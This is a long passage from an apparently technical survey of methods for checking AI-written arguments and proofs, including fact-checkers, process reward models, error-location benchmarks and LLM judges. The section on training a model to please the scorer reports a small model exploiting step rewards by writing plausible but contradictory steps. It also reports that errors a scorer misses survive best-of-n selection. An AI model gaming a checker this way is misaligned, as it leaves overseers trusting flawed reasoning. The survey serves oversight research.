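A capable model may not need a text to be split into smaller claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared checking whole claims against a document with splitting each into two to four smaller claims and checking those. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy, gave mixed results for smaller specialized checkers, and required two to four times as many checks. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that models checked numerical claims less well after splitting, because some of the sub-questions led them to side issues.

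Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each one. Splitting improved the verdicts substantially when the model saw each small claim with its own evidence. When the model saw the same full block of evidence with every small claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. In real use, nobody has marked the matching evidence in advance, so a search engine has to find it.

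Wrong labels on individual claims can also lead to a wrong verdict on the whole argument. Akhter and colleagues found that a checker did less damage when it abstained than when it gave a confident wrong answer. An overseer should therefore let the checker return "uncertain" and seek more evidence when it does.

### Checking research reports

A report that an AI agent compiles from many sources is much harder to check than a biography, because it can contain hundreds of claims and a difficult claim can take an expert hours. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on 621 sentences from 15 such reports, in fields such as public health and control theory. They had inserted errors into 120 sentences, and many others were unsupported as written. They kept sentences whole so that faulty splitting would not distort the results, and counted a sentence as unsupported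 if any part of it was.

Huang and colleagues give precision and recall for supported claims, so the share of errors each checker missed has to be estimated from them. The estimates below assume that about 60% of the sentences were supported, which fits the published figures.

| Checker | False-alarm rate | Approximate miss rate | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore, with GPT-4.1 | 63% | 20% | negligible |
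| SAFE, with GPT-4.1 | 59% | 20% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, with GPT-4.1 | 1% | 75% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-4.1 | 12% | 20% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 11% | 40% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-5 | 8% | 20% | not reported |

SAFE and VeriScore catch about four errors in five, but largely because they reject most of the claims they check. They compare claims with short search snippets and often label a claim "unsupported" when the snippets are inconclusive. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, makes the opposite mistake and accepts text on roughly the right topic as support. DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own checker, uses the whole report as context, searches for relevant documents, and then runs detailed queries on each one. This removes most of the false alarms, but the checker still misses about one error in five.

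Checking ten claims at a time lowers accuracy from 83% to 76%, a loss Huang and colleagues describe as small. Grouping would save about $285 on a report with 300 claims, but by the estimate above it would also miss roughly twice as many errors.

Human specialists did not do well alone either. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level researchers sentences to check from reports in their own fields, including 143 hidden test sentences with known answers. The researchers judged 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. Since 120 of the 143 contained an inserted error, they missed between 28% and 47% of the errors, depending on how many of their mistakes fell on the sound sentences. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed three checkers' verdicts and reasons in turn. Labelling the full collection of 944 sentences took more than 400 hours, or about 25 minutes per sentence, which comes to nearly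 $13 each at the specialists' average pay of about $30 an hour.

### True claims and invalid inferences

Even a checker that labelled every claim correctly would miss many bad steps, because it would not test whether one claim follows from another. Imagine a report on a county's bridges that contains this argument:

1. Every bridge on the county's repair list is more than 50 years old.
2. Mill Bridge is 60 years old.
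3. Therefore, Mill Bridge is on the repair list.

Suppose that county records confirm all three statements. The argument scores 3/3, or 100%, but its inference is invalid, because the county may have other old bridges that are not on the list. The report goes on to discuss another bridge:

1. Ferry Bridge opened in 1931.
2. It carries 20,000 vehicles a day.
3. Its design limit is 15,000 vehicles a day.
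4. Therefore, traffic on Ferry Bridge exceeds its design limit.

Ferry Bridge actually opened in 1934, so this argument scores 3/4, or 75%. Its conclusion is still sound because the argument never uses the opening date. The invalid argument therefore scores higher than the one that works.

The same thing happens with the eight-step proof about primes. Every statement in it is true, so a perfect fact-checker would pass the entire proof, despite the reversed condition in Step 5.

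With Mill Bridge, the overseer could at least look up the conclusion. But the conclusion of a research argument is usually new, so no source states it and a search is inconclusive. The overseer then has a list of supported premises but no evidence about whether the conclusion follows from them.

Some sentences contain an inference. Song and colleagues cite a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the connection, but checks of long claims like this are often inconclusive.

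To check an inference, the checker needs to know which earlier claims it uses, which an argument map records, and which assumptions are in force at that point. For example, the first step of the proof, "p is odd", is neither true nor false until the reader knows that p is a prime greater than 3. A stand-alone version of the step therefore has to include that condition, as do modules that carry their own premises. The checker can then test whether the premises, if true, would guarantee the new claim, without looking up the claim itself.

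Some recent systems keep part of this structure. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) splits each step of a model's reasoning into simple facts, but records each fact's step number and the steps it depends on. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) builds a tree of premises and conclusions, looks up the factual claims, and translates the reasoning into logical constraints. It then checks the logic with Z3, a program that tests whether a set of constraints is consistent. In the bridge report, a check on inferences would flag the conclusion about Mill Bridge. A fact-check would still flag Ferry Bridge's opening date, but the recorded dependencies would show that no other claim relies on it.

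## Scoring each step with a trained model

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1, to estimate how likely the step is to be correct. It evaluates each step against the problem and the earlier steps without looking anything up, so the conclusion can be new. Developers build these models mainly to train other models or to pick the best of several solutions, but an overseer can also use the scores to find bad steps.

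### Learning from human labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark as positive, negative or neutral each step of solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Neutral covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The resulting training set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 labels per solution.

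Labellers stopped at the first wrong step. This reduced their work, since they didn't have to decide how to label a valid deduction from a false result. But the training data has no labels for steps after an error, so the model's scores for those steps are hard to interpret.

Lightman and colleagues preferred to label solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as picking solutions at random.

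Training then adjusts the model so that its scores match the labels. With a label y of 1 for a sound step and 0 for a bad one, and a score r from the model, the usual penalty is:

loss = −Σ [ y × ln r + (1 − y) × ln(1 − r) ], summed over the labelled steps

A sound step that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3.

Lightman and colleagues tested the model by having it choose among many solutions to each of 500 problems held out of training. Its choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions in science and mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. These results show that the scores are good for ranking solutions, but the test would not detect whether a model that ranks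 well puts the error in the wrong place.

### Labels made by finishing the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with a second model, the completer. It takes a solution up to some step and finishes it N times. The system then compares the N final answers with the known correct answer, and labels the step in one of two ways:

hard label = 1 if at least one of the N answers is correct, and 0 otherwise

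soft label = (number of correct answers) / N

*Math-Shepherd* used N = 8 completions per step to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K grade-school word problems and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems, then trained on the hard labels. If the solutions averaged six steps, the labelling took about 21 million completions and no human reading.

The label records whether a solution can still reach the right answer after a step, which is possible even when the step is false. Take the problem "A shirt costs $40, and the shop takes 25% off. What do three shirts cost?" The answer is $90. Suppose a solution begins with "25% of $40 is $8", when the correct figure is $10. Five of the eight completions use the $8 and arrive at 3 × $32 = $96. The other three start again from the full price of $120 for three shirts and take three-quarters of it, which gives $90. The soft label is 3/8, or 0.375, and the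 hard label is 1. The reward model therefore learns to rate "25% of $40 is $8" as a good step.

A false step can often get a label of 1 even when repairs are rare. If each completion has a 10% chance of repairing the step, at least one of eight will do so 57% of the time, and at least one of 32 will do so 97% of the time. The opposite mistake occurs on hard problems. If the completer can finish correctly from a sound step only 20% of the time, all eight attempts fail 17% of the time, and the sound step gets a label of 0. Soft labels avoid this all-or-nothing scoring, but here they would average 0.1 for the false step and 0.2 for the sound one, which would be hard to tell apart with only eight completions.

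Proofs are a worse case because the last line is the statement to be proved, which a completer can always reach. In the earlier proof about primes, every completion after the bad Step 5 would presumably end with "p² − 1 is a multiple of 24", so the step would receive a perfect label of 8/8.

Researchers have tried to repair the labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) shows a model the rest of the solution and asks whether a later step corrects a flaw that began in the current one. If so, the current step counts as incorrect even though the final answer is right. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) drops the completions and rewards steps that move the model towards the correct answer. Its reward model locates errors better than one trained on completion labels, but labelling still requires knowing the answer.

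### From step scores to a verdict

A list of scores is not yet a verdict. Suppose a reward model gave the eight steps of the proof about primes these invented scores:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The common rules give different results.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30, at Step 7 |
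| Product | 0.03 |
| Geometric mean (the eighth root of the product) | 0.65 |
| First score below 0.5 | Step 5 |
| First score below 0.9 | Step 3 |

The minimum and the product each combine the scores into one number, which is enough to rank the whole argument against others, but neither is designed to locate the error. The lowest score here belongs to Step 7, which follows from its premises, although those premises are no longer supported. Flagging the first step that scores below 0.5 correctly picks out Step 5, but a threshold of 0.9 flags Step 3, which is sound, and a threshold of 0.3 flags nothing.

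Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, as does *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), while *Math-Shepherd* takes the minimum. The product is naturally read as the probability that every step is correct, but it shrinks as the argument gets longer, so a flawless 200-step argument whose steps all score 0.99 gets only 0.13. An eight-step argument with seven scores of 0.99 and one of 0.20 gets 0.19, so the product ranks it above the flawless argument, whereas the minimum ranks it below.

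Deleting a step can also raise the product, because it removes a factor below 1. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested this effect with seven reward models on two sets of problems. The test deleted one step from one of 32 solutions to each problem, rescored that solution and checked whether the system now chose a different solution. In all 14 combinations of model and problem set, the choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For one widely used reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the difference was only one or two points.

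The choice of rule had little effect on how many final answers were right. With the Qwen model and no deletions, the product picked a right answer to 372 of 500 MATH problems and the geometric mean to 369, so either rule will do if only the answer matters. But the two rules chose different solutions to 216 of the problems (43%), which matters to anyone who will rely on the argument.

### ProcessBench

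*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly measures how well a checker locates errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. For each solution, the checker must name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct.

Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors, using a reference solution. Three read each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution if no three of the five agreed, and in all they discarded about 30%. The test therefore leaves out many of the cases where the location of the error is most debatable, and probably makes checkers look better than they would on unfiltered arguments. On the hardest set, Omni-MATH, the first three readers agreed on only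 48% of the flawed solutions that remained.

The annotation also showed why completion labels fail on difficult problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on the grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A method that treats a correct answer as evidence of sound steps therefore starts with many mislabeled examples on difficult problems.

ProcessBench reports an F1 score, but it does not combine precision and recall as the F1 for factual claims did. If a is the share of flawed solutions where the checker names the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, then:

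F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker that accepts everything has b = 100% and a = 0, so its F1 is 0.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
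| GPRM-14B | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The first three rows and the last are original results from 2024. Reward models trained on human labels did much better at the time than those trained on completion labels, especially on the olympiad problems, but they were also built on different language models. The figures for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B come from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). GPRM-14B has the highest average among the trained scorers that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues compared in *GPRM* (November 2026). It still scores below o1-mini, a general model from 2024 that Zheng and colleagues asked to find the first error.

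On Omni-MATH, GPRM-14B identified the erroneous step in 72.5% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 21.7% of the correct ones. The correct solutions average 7.4 steps. If false alarms are independent and equally likely at every step, the false-alarm rate is about 3% per step, and a flawless 200-step argument would pass about once in 740 times.

### University proofs

University proofs usually lack the short final answers that ProcessBench problems have. In *FaithSieve*, Wang and colleagues tested whether three public reward models could locate errors in the 200 university-level proofs introduced earlier. They set each model's threshold on the ProcessBench grade-school problems, kept it fixed, and took the first step that scored below it as the error.

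| Checker | Threshold | Exact accuracy | Binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.904 | 47.5% | 64.0% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.344 | 47.5% | 64.5% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 0.501 | 12.0% | 37.0% |

Of the 200 proofs, 130 are correct, so a checker that accepted every proof would have scored 65% on both measures. That is better than all three reward models, though the checker would have found no errors. The Qwen model rejected 33 of the 70 flawed proofs but identified the wrong step as the error. The Eurus model gave the wrong verdict on 126 proofs, and only 70 proofs were flawed, so it must have rejected at least 56 sound ones.

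The thresholds are part of the problem. A score of 0.6 counts as an error from the Qwen model but as a pass from the other two, and a threshold that suits grade-school arithmetic may not suit topology. Studies often set thresholds using part of the test data. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, for example, uses the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the MATH portion of ProcessBench. An overseer checking a new kind of argument can't do this unless experts first label some examples.

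Wang and colleagues caution that they did not match the models in the comparison for size or computing budget. The Qwen model also did better on 200 simpler tasks, such as arithmetic and tracking shuffled objects, with an exact accuracy of 56.5%, against 51.0% for a larger general model that received only a prompt. The other two reward models scored 14.0% and 9.5%. A reward model can evidently work on new material, but the overseer has to test it on that material first.

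### Long traces and withdrawn steps

Before they answer, many models now write a long trace of working in which they try an approach, express doubt about it and start again. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 such traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Their test, DeltaBench, divides each trace into sections, 16 on average and up to 53. Annotators marked whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful, whether it changed strategy, and whether it reflected on earlier work.

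The best reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, missed about 70% of the bad sections, and 35% of its flags were right. A version with ten times as many parameters did slightly worse. The best prompted model, GPT-4 Turbo, missed 43%, and a similar share of its flags were right. Reward models had lower overall scores than prompted ones, but their performance declined less as traces grew longer, which He and colleagues attribute to scoring sections in sequence.

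He and colleagues flagged every section that scored more than one standard deviation below the mean, since thresholds from shorter solutions might not apply. The scores work better for deciding which sections to read first. The five sections of each trace that the Qwen model scored lowest included 83% of the bad sections that five picks could have covered. In a trace of 16 sections with no more than five bad ones, random picks would find about 31%. An overseer who has time to read a third of a trace could use the scores to choose which sections to read.

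DeltaBench also exposes a difficulty in deciding what counts as an error. Consider a trace with three steps:

1. 15 × 12 = 170.
2. Wait, 15 × 10 is 150 and 15 × 2 is 30, so 15 × 12 = 180.
3. Half of 180 is 90.

Step 1 is false, so a test for the first error would flag it. But the model retracts it immediately and Step 3 doesn't use it, so the flag is a false alarm for someone deciding whether to rely on the answer.

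Labelling in PRM800K would have stopped at Step 1. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes rules for labelling the steps after a mistake. A step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, counts as correct, so Steps 2 and 3 both do. A step that builds on the mistake counts as incorrect. If Step 3 had been "Half of 170 is 85", it would count as incorrect because its premise is wrong, even though the division is right. The rules help in training a scorer, but an auditor still needs the dependency graph to see whether the conclusion rests on a withdrawn step.

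When a model writes "wait", that is only weak evidence that it went on to fix an error. On average, about 68% of the reflections in the traces did not lead to the right answer, so a checker that ignored every step the model later questioned would miss errors that were never fixed. When the model also writes a finished argument, auditing that version avoids most of this problem, because it should no longer contain the abandoned attempts.

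### Scorers that write out their reasoning

The earlier reward models produce a score with no explanation. Newer ones first write an analysis of the step, which an overseer can read and dispute, and then give a verdict. GPRM, the model from Zhang and colleagues, receives the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps. It checks whether the current step is consistent with what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still serves the original problem.

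The model reads the later steps so that it can handle detours. Without them, it located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With them, it named the wrong step in 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that an odd-looking step may turn out to be a useful turning point, which a scorer cannot detect if it stops reading there.

Seeing the later steps may also mislead a scorer. In the proof about primes, Step 7 uses the false inference in Step 5 to reach a true theorem. A scorer that checks whether later steps make reasonable use of Step 5 might therefore pass it. Carrying verdicts forward has a similar risk, since one wrong verdict becomes part of the evidence for the next. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the benefits outweigh these risks for mathematical solutions, but long proofs with true conclusions are a harder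 case.

The approach also works to some extent outside mathematics. On records of AI agents carrying out tasks such as web shopping, GPRM-14B found the earliest faulty step 54% of the time without special training, compared with 45% for AgentDebug, a method built on GPT-4.1, and 28% for GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt.

### Labels from formal tools, and what labels cost

For some problems, software can decide whether a step is valid. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) treats each step of a logic problem as a separate inference and checks it with Z3, the constraint checker mentioned earlier. For grade-school word problems, it writes formal statements for Isabelle, a proof assistant. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates training steps from planning problems written in a formal language. Neither method depends on a completer reaching the right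 answer, but both are limited to steps that the tool can express. The reward model therefore has to generalize from puzzles and simple problems to whatever the overseer wants checked.

Labels can also come from a larger language model. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one to label the steps a system took to search for and answer factual questions, then audited the labels. The researchers agreed with 84% of the labels on 50 examples. In a second audit, by a frontier model, agreement varied by the kind of step. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, and labelling them required a partly subjective judgement about whether each one added anything useful. Even so, the overall agreement would have been a misleading guide to the reliability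 of the reasoning labels.

The model trained without step labels in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) beats its baseline, a prompted language model, by 8 to 14 F1 points across the ProcessBench sets. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), however, reports that a model it trained on automatically generated labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and concludes that real step annotations remain particularly important for finding errors.

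Those annotations are expensive. Annotating DeltaBench cost about $15 per trace, or roughly $18,500 in total. Labelling the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K at that price would cost over $1.1 million, although each should cost less because they are much shorter than DeltaBench traces. ProcessBench must have taken at least 17,000 expert readings, counting three for every solution it kept and five for every one it discarded.

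Running a trained scorer takes little compute by comparison. Lightman and colleagues' model scores all the steps in a single pass over the solution, and many public reward models are small enough to run on one graphics processor. Scorers that also write an analysis need more compute. GPRM processes the whole argument again for each step. If an argument has 200 steps of 50 words, an ordinary reward model processes 10,000 words, while GPRM processes about 2 million and writes 200 analyses. That much compute may be justified for one important proof, but less so for thousands of drafts.

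### Training a model to please the scorer

Developers also use the scores as rewards to train a model to write steps that score highly. *Math-Shepherd* reports that training the small model Mistral-7B in this way raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

But a reward model is a trained model that makes errors, and a writer can learn to exploit them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts such models with a check written as a program, which applies a fixed rule. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports one failure, in which a small model (half a billion parameters) trained only on step rewards tended to write long solutions whose steps looked plausible individually but contradicted each other. Its score for valid reasoning was 0.22, and rose to 0.60 when the final answer counted for 10% of the reward. Larger models may behave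 differently.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions has a milder version of the same effect. Lightman and colleagues found their most useful training examples by searching for wrong solutions that the reward model rated highly, and a system that keeps only the top-scoring draft in effect runs the same search. The errors that survive are disproportionately ones the scorer fails to detect. An overseer should therefore find out whether a reward model was used to train the writer or select the draft, and use a different checker if it was.

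## Language models that read the whole argument and report errors

A general language model can check an argument without special training. The overseer gives this judge model the whole argument and asks where the first error is. In *FaithSieve*, Wang and colleagues used a very simple version. Their prompt contains the problem and the numbered steps of the proof, and defines a wrong step as one with a false equation, an invalid deduction or an unjustified claim. The model may reply only "correct" or "step N", so the right reply for the earlier proof about primes is "step 5". One such check with GPT-5.4 used about 900 tokens (word fragments), including the prompt.

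GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on these proofs, given earlier, hides large differences between the kinds of mistake it made.

| Proofs | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Flawed proofs with the right step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style | 8 of 197 (4%) | 33 of 153 (22%) | 133 of 197 (68%) |
| University-level | 4 of 70 (6%) | 22 of 130 (17%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |

The judge accepted few flawed proofs, but it rejected about one sound proof in five and often identified the wrong step as the error. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the proofs, and its mistakes are probably easier to notice than a current model's. But a 64-token output limit on the university proofs made the judge's task harder, because it left no room to work through them.

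### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, written by stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. They counted any step as wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake, so the 780 include steps that are sound in themselves, like steps 7 and 8 of the proof about primes.

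The researchers asked 29 models to label every step and, separately, to name the first error. They report two averages, each combining the share of good steps passed and the share of bad steps caught, from which we can calculate the two shares. The estimates below assume that each model was better at passing good steps than at catching bad ones, which is the general pattern in the results. The last column gives the same F1 score that ProcessBench uses.

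| Judge | Bad steps missed | Good steps flagged | F1 for naming the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 2% | 2.5 |

Weak judges fail by passing nearly everything. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, so a respectable result on easier solutions is weak evidence of how a judge will do on hard ones. Another open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input. It also accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

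The wording of the request affected the results. When GPT-5 labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it flagged, its F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini's rose from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's F1 from 45.2 to 33.6. Labelling every step probably makes a model look more closely, which helps only if the model can recognize errors. Longer reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120B, whose F1 for labelling steps rose from 61.5 at its lowest effort setting to 74.6 at its highest.

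The share of errors a judge catches also depends on which model wrote the solution. Claude's errors were the easiest for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude to catch. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini may have missed its own errors because they were subtler, rather than because models are blind to their own mistakes.

### Judging with the solution in hand

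A reference solution should make the task easier, because the judge can compare the solution it is checking with the reference instead of solving the problem itself. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this with six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Every solution the models checked was wrong, and they had to identify the first wrong step.

| Judge and problems | No reference | With reference | With a corrected version |
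|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school problems | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, competition problems | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, school problems | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, competition problems | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |

The reference solution helped, but GPT-4o still misidentified the faulty step in more than half of the competition solutions. One reason is that the reference often solves the problem differently from the student. In one problem about the kitchens on a space station, the reference first works out the number of rooms in each of three cylinders, while the student sets up an equation for the whole station. The student makes no mistake until the last step, which gives the number of kitchens in one cylinder instead of all three, but few of the steps before it match steps in the reference.

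Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had the judge first correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible, then compare the two versions. The last column of the table shows the results. The extra stage can also lower scores. On the school problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Math scored 45.0% with no reference and 19.1% with this method. It often left the original error in place and distorted later steps to reach the known answer.

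GPT-5.4's scores of 60% to 68% on the *FaithSieve* proofs suggest that later models do better without any reference, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The best problem-solver is not necessarily the best judge. On *Hard2Verify*, the ranking of judges roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, but Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's attempt. Kong and colleagues also found that, on advanced proofs, the models that were better at proving were not always better at checking.

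### Six judges and three prompts

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked how large a model must be to judge a proof. They compared two frontier models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with four smaller open models (GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 at 35 and 122 billion). The models judged machine-written olympiad proofs from three collections graded by human experts (IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench). Where the experts had given marks out of 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The researchers gave the models no reference solution or marking scheme, and scored only their verdicts, not where they located errors.

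The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Average scores across the prompts ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. Most of the gap came from accepting flawed proofs, which the smaller models did at a rate averaging 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models. The rates at which the two groups rejected sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

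The smaller models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues put each question to a judge three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. On this measure the smaller models trailed by up to 25%. An overseer who runs an inconsistent judge only once may get a verdict that a second run would reverse.

All six models were sensitive to the prompt. One of the three prompts demanded a strict step-by-step evaluation, which lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% at the high reasoning setting. Under this prompt, the models accepted few flawed proofs but also rejected many sound ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working line by line may miss how a later part of the proof settles an earlier doubt. But labelling every step had helped GPT-5 on *Hard2Verify*, so an overseer can't tell in advance which style will suit a judge and needs to test the prompts on some expert-graded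 arguments.

### Repeating the flaw and repairing it

Naik and colleagues noticed two patterns in the explanations that judges gave for accepting flawed proofs. In the first, the judge repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it without testing it. GPT-OSS-120B did this with a proof that combined two inequalities in an invalid way. On Step 5 of the proof about primes, such a judge might write that the product is a multiple of 4, that multiples of 8 are multiples of 4, and that the product is therefore a multiple of 8.

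The second habit is to repair the argument silently. When given a proof with an incomplete case analysis, GPT-OSS-120B made up the missing justification and passed the proof. On Step 5, the judge might reason that one of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 8 and the step is correct. This reasoning is true but appears nowhere in the proof. A capable judge may be especially prone to this habit because it can easily supply missing reasoning. An overseer can look for the habit by checking whether each reason the judge gives appears in the text.

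Different instructions counter each habit. Under one prompt, the judge must write down each claim and its premises, then check whether the claim follows. The prompt mentions reversed if-then statements, the fault in Step 5. Another prompt uses the habit of repairing to find errors: the judge must act as an editor, repair the proof, and reject it if it needs any specific change.

Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for a set of prompts like these by testing them on 140 flawed proofs with GPT-OSS-120B. It arrived at twelve prompts, and at least one of them led the model to the marked error in 137 of the proofs. The strictest prompt alone found 108. The same twelve found only 90 with Qwen3.5-35B, so they were partly specific to GPT-OSS-120B. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, marked the errors using the correct proof and the marking scheme, and the researchers inspected only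 15 of the 140.

### Twelve calls and a threshold of eight

An overseer can't simply reject a proof whenever one of the twelve prompts produces an objection. Individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs, and the combined rate would be at least as high. A second automated search therefore looked for a set of prompts and a voting rule with high balanced accuracy. The result makes twelve calls to the same model:

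- Five use an identical general grading prompt.
- Seven use one specialized prompt each. These include checking step by step, comparing what the proof shows with what the problem asks, checking the conditions of every theorem, and grading by topic.

The proof passes if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it. On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, about the level of the frontier models. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble missed 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the sound ones, the lowest false-alarm rate of any judge in the comparison. The larger GPT-5.2, at high reasoning, missed only 5% of the flawed proofs, so an overseer who worries most about misses would still prefer it.

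The threshold would work much better if the calls made independent mistakes. Suppose each call accepts 40% of flawed proofs and 85% of sound ones. With twelve independent calls and a threshold of eight acceptances, the ensemble would accept about 6% of flawed proofs and 98% of sound ones. In practice, calls to the same model tend to go wrong on the same proofs, so the gain is smaller.

Varying the prompts reduces this overlap. Naik and colleagues also ran the best single prompt twelve times, and it was less accurate and less consistent than the varied set, even with the most favourable threshold chosen afterwards. On a doubtful proof, the number of acceptances was close to the threshold, so the verdict changed between runs. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt, so the model evidently has to check the proof separately with each set of instructions.

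### 241 votes

Wang and colleagues tested repetition on a larger scale. They used the arguments from the 200 simpler tasks mentioned earlier, half of them flawed. Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode off, judged each argument 241 times, and they took its most common answer as the verdict.

| Votes | Exact accuracy | Binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| 33 | 51.6% | 53.8% |
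| 241 | 51.0% | 53.0% |

Voting makes a judge more likely to give its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a judge identifies the real error in 40% of readings and reports the same sound step in the other 60%. One reading is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 241 is almost never right. Extra votes raise accuracy on arguments where the judge's most common answer is right and lower it on the rest, and in this experiment the two effects roughly cancelled out.

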